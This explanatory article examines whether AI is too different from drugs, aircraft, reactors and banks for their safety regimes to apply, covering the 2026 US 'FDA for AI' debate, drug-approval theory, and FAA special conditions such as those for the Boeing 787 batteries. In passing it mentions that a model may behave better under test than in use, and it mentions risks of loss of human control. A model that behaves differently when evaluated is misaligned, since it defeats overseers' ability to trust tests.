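# Claims that AI is too different for other industries' safety rules, and how to judge them

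## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Most governments hold banks and the makers of medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors to a safety regime, meaning the whole set of rules, tests, inspections, reports and penalties that keeps a sector's dangers in check. Proposals to build something similar for artificial intelligence became common in 2023. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the research group AI Now Institute, describes a "growing chorus" that year of regulators and industry leaders calling for scrutiny of AI systems before they reach the market. People often reply that AI is too unlike drugs or aircraft for such rules to work on it. This reply is a claim of difference. It can be true of all such rules, some of them or none, and it is made both by people who want stricter rules for AI and by people who want no rules.

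### The quarrel over an "FDA for AI"

In the United States, the argument intensified in 2026 over a comparison between AI and drugs. In April, the AI company Anthropic decided that its most capable model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer networks, according to the law professor Stavros Gadinis in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). The White House began developing a way to vet later models, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

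On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, described the plan on television. He said models that might create security holes should go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines Americans may buy. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) gives the full remark, which is modest because Hassett was speaking only of models with a particular danger and of an order still under study. Most replies took the comparison without these qualifications.

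One of them was *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post on the newsletter Out of Control. It refers to a critique of AI licensing that "we wrote in 2023", which the AI Now Institute lists under the names of Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. The post's case against Hassett rests partly on how AI differs from drugs. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". A drug maker can test a pill for its specific use, but a model has any number of uses, most of them harmless. And because models produce speech, requiring approval first might amount to prior restraint, a form of advance censorship that American courts almost never allow.

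The White House backed away within hours. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). By 21 May, the day set for the signing, the draft order had little in common with drug approval. James Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, writes that companies could choose whether to take part, that those that did would give the government access to a model for 90 days before launch, and that a clause ruled out reading the order as authority for a compulsory licence. President Trump called off the ceremony about an hour beforehand, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

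Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, also thinks Hassett's FDA comparison was a bad one, because the regulators differ, whatever the nature of AI. The FDA is a civilian agency created by Congress. It takes public comment on its rules, and people can challenge its decisions in court. The draft assigned model testing to the National Security Agency, which works in secret.

Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Under the order, agencies build classified tests of hacking skill, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how much skill makes a model a "covered frontier model". (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, then let the government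 examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer may also choose those partners together with officials. Every step is voluntary, and the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), again states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause governs how officials may interpret the order and does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies took the order as a sign that the advocates of speed were still prevailing.

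On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times: "There will not be an FDA for AI." He said a central agency would mean developers needed "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". But the government was already stopping releases without such an agency. According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*, it had by then forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and paused the launch of a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had already described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This annoyed people on both sides. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's chief adviser on AI until March, warned that limits on access to the best models would undercut Trump's own strategy.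 Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute suggested in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that this improvised approach might be worse than an FDA for AI.

### What the existing regulators do

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed a licence for frontier models. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, it noted that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But the American regimes in those four fields work quite differently from one another.

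Before selling a new drug, a company must get the FDA's permission to test it on people, run trials in stages, and submit results showing that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA then decides whether the drug can be sold and what its label may claim. This pattern, in which a firm must run tests and a regulator uses the results to permit or forbid the next step, is called approval regulation.

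The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of each type of aircraft, the factory that builds it, and each aircraft that leaves the factory. It also licenses pilots and mechanics. When a fault shows up in service, the FAA can order all owners to repair it, or can ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and operation of each reactor based on a safety analysis that the applicant must supply. It keeps inspectors permanently at every operating plant and can order a shutdown.

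Several agencies regulate banks, including the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They decide who may run a bank, send examiners to inspect its books, require enough capital to absorb losses, and restrict or close a bank that doesn't meet their requirements. They do not test each loan or account before a bank offers it.

Anyone who claims that "safety regulation" does not suit AI has to rule out at least four different things. Each can be divided into components: testing before sale, a power to refuse release, on-site inspection, incident reporting, and recall. A country can adopt one component without the others.

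### An industry with several positions

The chief executive of at least one AI company argues against the claim that AI is too different for other industries' safety rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls "cars, airplanes, or drugs" the best analogy for present AI, since these too are essential products that can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants rules modelled on the FAA's. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a public agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if a model presented unacceptable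 risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hire people to attack their own defences, work with the government against serious intruders, and report safety incidents promptly.

Amodei's proposal borrows the FAA's testing, incident reports and power to ground aircraft. It has no counterpart to the pilot's licence or the certificate for each aircraft, and it limits the government's power to four named risks.

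Two rivals chose other precedents, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers the model of FINRA, the body that American stockbrokers pay for and that polices them under federal oversight. Its AI equivalent would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition of market access. Sam Altman of OpenAI takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model and proposes an American-led forum that certifies countries and companies. All three men accept outside testing before release, but they disagree about who should have the final say and how soon anyone should have it.

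Other people in the industry wanted less. Görgen, citing the Washington Post, reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk each spoke to Trump in the hours before he dropped the May order. By July, however, Musk was praising the Hassabis plan. Smaller developers also have a stake, because a certification process that Google can easily staff could be too much for a start-up. Amodei replies in Fortune (2026) that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

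None of these designs had become federal law by December 2026. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among legislators, and Gadinis counted three rival schemes in Washington: a pause until a new cabinet agency exists (Senator Bernie Sanders), an office able to block a release (John Thune, the Senate majority leader), and a FINRA for AI under the Treasury. Trump and six AI firms then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in Alessandro Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026),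 Amodei asked for legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. The last two have no counterpart at the FAA, which does not tell Boeing how fast to design its next aircraft. Eva Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of both houses in January, according to Andrew Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

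### Three strengths, three remedies

People who say that AI is different may be making any of three claims, and they often use evidence for the most modest claim to support the most ambitious one.

The broad claim is that no existing regime fits AI. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) comes close to making it. The writer objects to government licensing as such, arguing that standards should grow out of practice and keep changing as the technology does. Proving the broad claim would require showing that the rules for drugs, aircraft, reactors, banks and many other industries each fail to fit AI. Most replies to Hassett discuss only the FDA, so they fall far short of this. The broad claim also doesn't necessarily favour light rules. Amodei expects that the strongest systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airliners, and infers that the rules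 may then have to be stricter than those he proposes now.

The one-regime claim is that a particular regime does not fit AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* mostly makes this claim about drug approval. Even if the post is entirely right that drug approval would not work for AI, bank-style examiners or aviation-style incident reports might still do some good. The post itself supports voluntary testing, shared information and common standards.

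The one-rule claim is that a particular rule does not fit a particular feature of AI. The FDA regulates medical AI as a medical device. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues that this made sense for narrow software that never changed, but makes much less sense for systems that their makers can retrain and update in real time. Its example is a program for reading chest X-rays, which can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorised for five in the United States. Because the complaint is narrow, the agency could address it by changing how it handles updates and broad functions, while keeping its other rules.

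Amodei also makes a claim about a single rule, in this case for medicines. The FDA's multi-stage testing is based on the assumption that most drug candidates fail, and he argues that AI may soon produce candidates for which that is too pessimistic. He therefore wants the FDA to decide now what it would need before accepting a computer simulation in place of, say, some animal tests. His support for a quicker FDA for drugs that AI helps design is consistent with his call for an FAA for AI models, because the two claims concern different products and different rules.

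The claim that AI is different is separate from any proposal for what to do about it. Some people want an exemption, meaning release from a rule, with or without a substitute that protects people equally well. Krishnan's position amounts to an exemption from any licence, and the substitute is a review that a company may decline.

Others want to delay binding rules. Amodei's essay explains this position, which he used to hold. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law drafted then might have required much pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort. So the company backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents, and left other requirements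 for later. Amodei now says the time for waiting is over. A request for delay should include a condition for ending it, and this one did, since binding rules were to follow once the risks had taken a definite shape.

The third remedy is a new regime made for AI. OpenAI published a framework for one in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the framework covers federal pre-emption (national law overriding state law) far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions that would be used to assess models. Until those exist, a new regime has the same practical effect as a delay. New regimes also tend to borrow from other industries. Gadinis wants an independent board to write standards for AI laboratories and auditors to check them, a design taken from international accounting, where the standard-setting body was set up by the profession in 1973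 and became independent of it only in 2001.

Any strength of claim can go with any remedy, so it helps to ask a speaker for both. Some arguments don't depend on whether AI differs from other products, though they may still be good arguments. Trump's worry about China would apply to any product in which China competes. The newsletter post opens with beta blockers, a type of heart drug, and cites estimates that the FDA's slow approval of them led to thousands of deaths a year. If the estimates are right, they count against the way the FDA treats drugs, and would do so even if AI were exactly like a drug. Gadinis's objection that the president can now dismiss the head of almost any federal agency is about a problem with the agencies.

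### The differences people cite

The features below come up most often. Opponents of licensing cite most of them, and people open to licensing concede several. Whether each feature is real and which component it would affect are separate questions.

- Models have short lives: months on the market, against the decade or more that a drug spends in development.
- A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its makers therefore seldom make the specific claims against which a regulator could test whether it works, as the AI Now Institute grants.
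- Good behaviour in a controlled setting may not carry over to the world outside, where people use the system in ways the testers did not try. The AI Now Institute concedes this as well.
- Developers can change a system after release, so that the product in use is no longer the one a regulator examined.
- The range of outputs is far wider than that of a pacemaker or a scanner.
- Much of the output is speech, which the American constitution protects.
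- The technology moves faster than legislatures do. Amodei reckons that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to a system with the abilities of a whole country of geniuses.
- One model serves many trades at once, so a delay holds up its benefits in all of them.
- Foreign developers stay outside an American licence. Sacks predicted in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking skills within six months, whatever American laboratories did.
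- Whoever has a copy of a model's weights can run and alter it, which leaves the maker with nothing to recall.

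## What must be true of a product for a safety regime to work on it?

An AI model's short life or huge range of outputs matters to a regulator only if some rule depends on products being long-lived or narrow. Identifying such rules requires looking at how they work. Drug approval is the natural place to start because people fight over it more than over any other regime, and economists and political scientists have worked out in some detail why it yields the evidence it does.

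### A drug's path to market

A company tests a promising molecule on animals first. Before giving it to any person, the company must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application with the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the human trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, reviewers have 30 days to look for unreasonable risks to the volunteers. They can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trials, but they rarely do. Under the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, if the agency doesn't respond, trials may begin 30 days after it receives the application.

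The trials then grow in stages. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people and spend several months finding out how much of it the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on to phase 2, which lasts up to two years and gathers more data on side effects from up to several hundred patients. A third of those reach phase 3, which runs for one to four years with 300 to 3,000 patients, enough to show whether the drug helps and to catch rarer side effects. Of these, 25 to 30% pass, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases.

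The company and the agency agree beforehand on what will count as success. This measure, called the end point, may stand in for what patients care about. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a shrinking tumour, which doctors can verify sooner than remission.

The company then assembles a New Drug Application, which contains data from two large controlled trials, a description of the factory and its quality controls, and a proposed label. FDA staff write their own assessment of the benefits and risks. The agency can approve the drug, refuse it, or approve it on condition that the company runs further trials.

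Oversight continues after the drug goes on sale. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. The FDA can require new studies or a different label. Companies recall as many as a thousand prescription drugs a year, mostly without a formal order. A company that wants to change an approved drug can file a supplement that builds on the original evidence instead of starting again.

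### Why a veto produces evidence

Under approval regulation, a company must produce evidence from tests before it can sell its product. Other licences can also keep a product off the market, but some require only a fee or a form. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that combining compulsory tests with the power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger proof than the company does.

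Henry and Ottaviani model this idea mathematically in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). The company pays for every test and earns the same amount from approval whether the drug is good or bad. The regulator gains G from approving a good drug and loses L from approving a bad one. As results come in, both sides revise the probability q that the drug is good. If the regulator had to decide immediately, approval would be worth qG − (1 − q)L to her, so she would approve if q were above L/(G + L). If L is three times G, that cutoff is 75%.

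Suppose the company chooses when to stop testing, and the regulator can only approve or reject what it submits. (American drug companies were in roughly this position early in the twentieth century.) The company stops testing when q reaches 75%, because that is enough for approval and more tests would only cost money. If the regulator can ask for more tests, she holds out for, say, 90%, because extra evidence is useful to her and free. The company then has to keep testing if it wants to sell.

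Because companies are less likely to clear a higher bar, they give up sooner on drugs with poor early results, including some that would have turned out well. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator does better to commit in advance to a somewhat lower standard, because companies then keep testing for longer. They liken this to the FDA's position after Congress strengthened its powers in 1962. If tests cost nothing and delay does no harm, no other arrangement is better. But if tests are expensive or delay is harmful, society can be better off when the company decides when to stop testing. A veto therefore leads to more testing of promising products and less of doubtful ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile for AI depends on how expensive AI tests are and how much harm delay does, which nobody can infer from drugs.

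Companies also have to keep returning to the regulator for approval. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable firm needs the FDA's good opinion for whatever it is developing next. Carpenter and Ting (2004), in *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, find in a related model that large and experienced firms generally do better even when the regulator isn't biased towards them. If that is right, the success of big firms is poor evidence of regulatory capture, where regulation is bent towards the interests of the firms it governs.

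Both models assume that the regulator can see every experiment. A third model, in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009), also assumes that the experiments are unbiased. These assumptions are roughly true for drugs because a good deal of law, medicine and commerce makes them so.

### Six conditions

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help approval regulation work for drugs, and ask how far frontier models meet them.

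A regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug regulator approves a molecule, which is the same in every pill and falls into a category defined by law. Because the molecule stays the same, statisticians can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. A frontier model is harder to define. Its developer or a customer can change its behaviour by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or by connecting it to software that lets it do more, and nobody has settled how much change makes a new product. There is also no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so rule-makers have used stand-ins such as the computing power used in training. The AI Now Institute points out that the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, 10^26 arithmetic operations, was just above the computing power used to train the largest model then in use, so it covered no model on the market.

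Approval before sale may also come too late for an AI model. A drug that fails its trials stays off the market and harms nobody, but thieves could copy the weights of a model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval might have to come before a large training run.

The regulator also has to know which companies are responsible for a product. Drug development is expensive, and a company must claim its molecule publicly to get a patent, so the firms are well known. The makers of the leading AI models are well known too, but the companies that adapt and sell those models often make safety decisions themselves, with less expertise and without full access to the original model. Drug companies and banks also have compliance departments that regularly produce records. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell could point to only the beginnings of this in AI, at OpenAI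 and Anthropic. This difference is weak evidence that AI technology is different, because firms set up compliance departments when the law makes them.

Carpenter and Ezell find that AI fits drug regulation worst, perhaps, when it comes to testing. Many drugs strain the liver, and toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades, so they know what to look for, how to measure it and how often to expect it. A trial with thousands of patients will usually produce enough cases to count. With frontier models, experts can name some possible disasters but can't put a probability on them, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failings. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms, which share its main weakness, that people test only for what they have already imagined.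 None of the stress tests run before the 2008 crisis included a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests of AI models have two further problems, since the questions may have been in the training data and a model may behave better under test than in use.

A safety regime also depends on whether outsiders can see the testing. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because the company must register the drug with the FDA and work through hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians. Even here visibility has limits. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. The theory of the veto would predict this, since the drugs were already on sale. Another possible explanation comes from a government audit, cited by the AI Now Institute, that attributed the problem to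 weak incentives for doctors and patients to take part.

AI developers show outsiders much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors who get confidential information usually do so under private contracts, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best practice of January 2026, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The American order of June 2026 was voluntary and left developers free to refuse any examination.

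Approval also does little if companies can develop and sell a product in secret. Insurers generally pay only for listed drugs from licensed providers, so a secret medicine has few buyers, though food supplements and home-grown cannabis do escape this control. Carpenter and Ezell see some hope of detecting secret AI development, even though software seems easier to hide, because training a frontier model takes vast amounts of computing power in large data centres, which their owners, and perhaps regulators, can notice. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken this check, and so would laboratories in countries with laxer rules. Gaps in foreign rules matter more for AI than for drugs because the harm from a model can spread so easily.

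The last condition is an industry structure that supports the others. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best with a fairly small number of firms, though they admit there is no proof. Drug regulators also get help from doctors, who can decline to prescribe an approved drug, and from insurers, who can decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute finds few such checks in AI, where no profession comparable to medicine stands between the product and the public. The buyer is often an employer or a bank, while the person harmed by a mistake is a job applicant or a borrower who may not know that AI was involved.

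Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective FDA-style approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but they warn against reading their paper as "an impossibility result". Drugs did not meet the conditions at first either. The law of 1906 let the government act against bad medicines only once they were on sale. Congress required evidence of safety before sale in 1938 and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, and the science of drug testing developed alongside the rules. Anyone who says that AI fails a condition should therefore also say whether a law could create that condition. A duty to register models would make firms easier to identify, for example, but no law can supply the missing statistics on catastrophes. Learning from experience is also risky if an early failure could be a disaster from which there is no recovery. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this problem but do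 not solve it.

### Aircraft and banks

Other regimes have different conditions. The FAA requires flight tests to certify an airliner, but it also relies heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and built the aircraft, rather than on crash counts from a large trial fleet. Safety engineers list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be, and show what prevents it. They may set this out as a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

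This kind of safety regime works only if the builders understand their product well enough to trace a failure from cause to effect, the regulator has staff who can follow the reasoning, and engineers can speak freely. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The FAA had handed over so much of the work on the plane that, according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

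The same difference between AI and other products can matter a lot to one safety regime and little to another. AI developers can record what data they used, how they trained a model and which safeguards they added, but they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer or predict what it will do next. That is a serious obstacle to aircraft-style evidence and a much smaller one to drug-style evidence, since a trial can show that a pill works even if nobody knows how. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, likened complex drugs to "black-box algorithms". The rarity of catastrophes is a bigger problem for drug-style evidence, because it leaves too few cases for the statistics on which drug approval depends, whereas engineers routinely analyse accidents that have never happened.

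Bank supervisors monitor the firm. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter, including what a bank holding company spends on outside lawyers, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. This kind of supervision requires a known firm, orderly records and many trained examiners, but the product can change and need not have a single release for regulators to approve or reject.

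For AI the first of these exists, the second could follow from a legal duty, and the third would take years. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for examining the whole company. An AI system can do harm inside the firm without ever reaching a customer, and findings about a particular system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes it. The AI Now Institute likewise thinks that financial regulation may be a better template than the FDA for regulating general-purpose models. But a regime that suits its subject can still fail badly, as financial supervision did when the stress tests before 2008 missed the danger.

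### Taking a regime apart

The FDA runs more than one safety regime. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the agency mostly inspects food and does not generally approve it before sale. The AI Now Institute divides the FDA's work on drugs into approval before sale, monitoring afterwards, and the production of information.

It concludes that approval carries over best to an AI application with a stated purpose, because testers can check whether the application fulfils it. Approval carries over worst to the general-purpose model underneath, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Monitoring AI is hard because systems change constantly and often combine parts from several suppliers, which makes faults difficult to trace. Tools for producing information carry over most easily, because a government can require developers to document their training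 data, label AI systems and report harmful incidents without first deciding whether a model is safe. These conclusions come from an expert workshop and follow-up research, so they are informed judgements about rules that nobody had tried on AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear field for lessons about AI. Many of them discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most analyses stress that the agency's model would fit AI poorly. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Few authors conclude that the nuclear record is useless. Several propose combining functions from different bodies, and some would control computer chips instead, since chips are physical objects and come from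 a small number of suppliers. However, control over chips does nothing about a trained model whose weights are already public.

The works on domestic safety rules are more hopeful. They recommend fixed limits on acceptable risk, an outside body with expert staff, incident reporting, and liability rules under which operators carry insurance. Hatz rightly argues that an analogy can be a useful source of concepts or warnings even between very different technologies. But a borrowed rule will work only if the two fields are alike in whatever respect the rule depends on, and the review covers proposals rather than results.

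The parts of a safety regime support one another, which complicates taking it apart. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's power to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to refuse approval, and the AI Now Institute finds that the agency's influence drops once a drug is on the market. A country that adopted incident reporting for AI without any veto would need to get its leverage from fines, insurance or government contracts instead. The European system of CE marking, which Brundage and colleagues describe, shows one way to regulate most products without a veto. Only high-risk products need an outside assessor, and other manufacturers declare for themselves that they meet the safety rules. These manufacturers must still test the product, keep the technical file and accept legal responsibility, and authorities can order recalls.

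Set against the conditions, the main components come out as follows.

| Component | What it depends on | What it can do without | Position for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse release | A defined product, known firms, measurable risk, visible testing, development that is hard to hide | Very little | Weakest on defining the product and measuring the risk |
| Compulsory testing, with results sent to a regulator | A known developer, a specific version to test, access for outsiders | Exact probabilities of harm | Possible for dangers that testers can name; developers still control most access |
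| Evidence about design, as in aviation | Builders who can explain how failures arise, expert reviewers, staff free to object | Large numbers of past cases | Good records are possible; explanations of behaviour are incomplete |
| Continuous supervision of the firm, as in banking | A known firm, orderly records, enough examiners | A fixed product or a single moment of release | The leading firms are known; examiners and standard records are lacking |
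| Incident reporting | People who notice harm, a firm with a duty to report it, a way to tell versions apart | Any forecast of the harm | Possible now for known developers; harder for altered copies |
| Recall | A maker who can reach the copies in use | Measurement of risk before sale | Possible while the developer runs the model itself; not once the weights are public |
| Liability and insurance | Proof of what caused the harm, a firm able to pay | Approval before sale | Cause is hard to prove when several firms had a hand in the system |

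## How do safety regimes handle a product their rules did not foresee?

American aviation regulators encounter unfamiliar technology so often that they have had a standing procedure for it since at least 1967. The rules for airliners cover wings, engines, seats and batteries in great detail, but manufacturers eventually design something the rules did not anticipate. The FDA has a comparable procedure for new kinds of medical device. Under both procedures, the manufacturer must still show that the product is safe.

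### Special conditions and equivalent safety

Under the current aviation rules, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the FAA prescribes special conditions if a "novel or unusual" design feature makes the existing standards inadequate or inappropriate for an aircraft. These are extra safety standards for that design, and they must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules.

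A feature can count as novel without being revolutionary, because the FAA compares it with the technology envisaged in its standards. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) covered the crashworthiness of the Boeing 787's carbon-fibre fuselage. Its *Special Conditions* (2012) for the same aircraft covered inflatable lapbelts on side-facing seats, and in 2016 the FAA proposed special conditions for a small Cessna jet with a new kind of winglet. In aviation, a manufacturer that successfully claims its product is different usually has to meet more requirements.

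The FAA's *What is a special condition?* defines a special condition as a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how these conditions are written. The FAA office that certifies the aircraft prepares a paper on where the existing rules fall short and what might fill the gap. It develops the conditions with the manufacturer's full participation, publishes a draft for comment, and then issues the final version.

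When a design departs from a suitable existing rule, the FAA can make a finding of equivalent level of safety, which means that other factors compensate for the unmet provisions and make the design as safe as one that follows the rule. For instance, when the FAA ordered manufacturers to review airliner fuel tanks in 2001, it allowed its offices to accept a review that did not meet some provisions if something else compensated for them. Airships, gliders and other unconventional aircraft may have no standards of their own, so the FAA applies whichever existing requirements suit the design or writes criteria that give equivalent safety.

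Case-by-case work is laborious. By 2009 the FAA was processing so many exemptions, special conditions and equivalence findings for small jets that its *Certification of Turbojets* proposed general rules to replace them. Drones and new types of reactor have strained case-by-case methods even more.

The procedure also needs an existing level of safety to match. Regulators can require a new aircraft battery to be as safe as the old kind because they settled long ago how safe the old kind must be. No American law sets such a level for frontier models, so anyone writing special conditions for one would first have to decide how safe the model must be.

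### The De Novo route for medical devices

Most new medical devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. New kinds of device have no equivalent, so since 1976 the law has automatically put them in class III, the highest-risk class, which generally requires the FDA's full approval. A simple, low-risk invention could therefore face the same process as an artificial heart valve.

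Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to deal with this problem. The maker asks the FDA to put the device in a lower class, and must show that the controls for that class give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Some of these controls, such as the duty to report injuries, apply to nearly all devices. For a device of moderate risk, the FDA adds special controls written for that type, which might include performance tests or label warnings. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later makers can get their devices cleared by comparison with the first one. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in class III.

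The FDA's De Novo process can lighten the rules for a device, which the FAA's special conditions seldom do for an aircraft, but the manufacturer must justify the lighter treatment with evidence about risk. Neither system gives a manufacturer an advantage just because the rules don't mention its product. The aircraft cannot carry passengers until the FAA has set the conditions, and the device starts in the strictest class. By contrast, an American AI developer may release a model unless a law forbids it.

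### The batteries of the Boeing 787

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. One would be the aircraft's main battery, and another of the same model would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Boeing and the FAA expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries.

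The general rules for airliner batteries dated from 1965. The FAA added to them in the late 1970s, after fires in nickel-cadmium batteries, but the additions did not cover lithium-ion batteries. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) on the 787's batteries explains that lithium-ion cells are much more prone than earlier types to thermal runaway, in which a cell's temperature and pressure keep rising without any outside heat. Many also contain a flammable liquid. Makers of mobile phones and electric cars had already run into these problems.

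The FAA wrote nine special conditions, which took effect in November 2007. They required automatic control of charging, prohibited hazardous amounts of gas from building up in the aircraft, and applied the rule on flammable fluids to airliner batteries for the first time. The second condition required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked the FAA for stricter conditions, including a way to put out a battery fire in flight. It sent one of the FAA's own studies of how lithium-ion cells catch fire. It also objected to any mention of an "equivalent level of safety" that might weaken the duty to prevent fires. The FAA replied that its conditions were intended to prevent such fires and issued them unchanged.

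Boeing then had to prove that the batteries met the conditions. It had hired the French firm Thales to design the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa of Japan to make the batteries. According to the NTSB, Boeing classified a battery venting smoke and fire as catastrophic, which meant it must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. It classified venting without fire as hazardous, with a limit of once in 10 million hours. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, and designed protections against it. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would, at most, make that one cell vent smoke.

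This assumption rested largely on a test that GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent.

Boeing estimated the failure rate from the record of about 14,000 similar cells that GS Yuasa had supplied for industrial use. None had failed, and Boeing calculated that venting would occur about once in 10 million flight hours. A record with no failures can support such a figure. If nothing fails in N hours, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, and 14,000 cells running continuously would pass 30 million hours in about three months. A 787's two batteries contain 16 cells, so establishing the same limit for the whole aircraft would take about four years. But the calculation is valid only if cells fail as rarely in an aircraft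 as on the ground, and cells in an aircraft face added stresses, such as changes in altitude. GS Yuasa judged the conditions to be similar, but investigators found no documented analysis comparing them.

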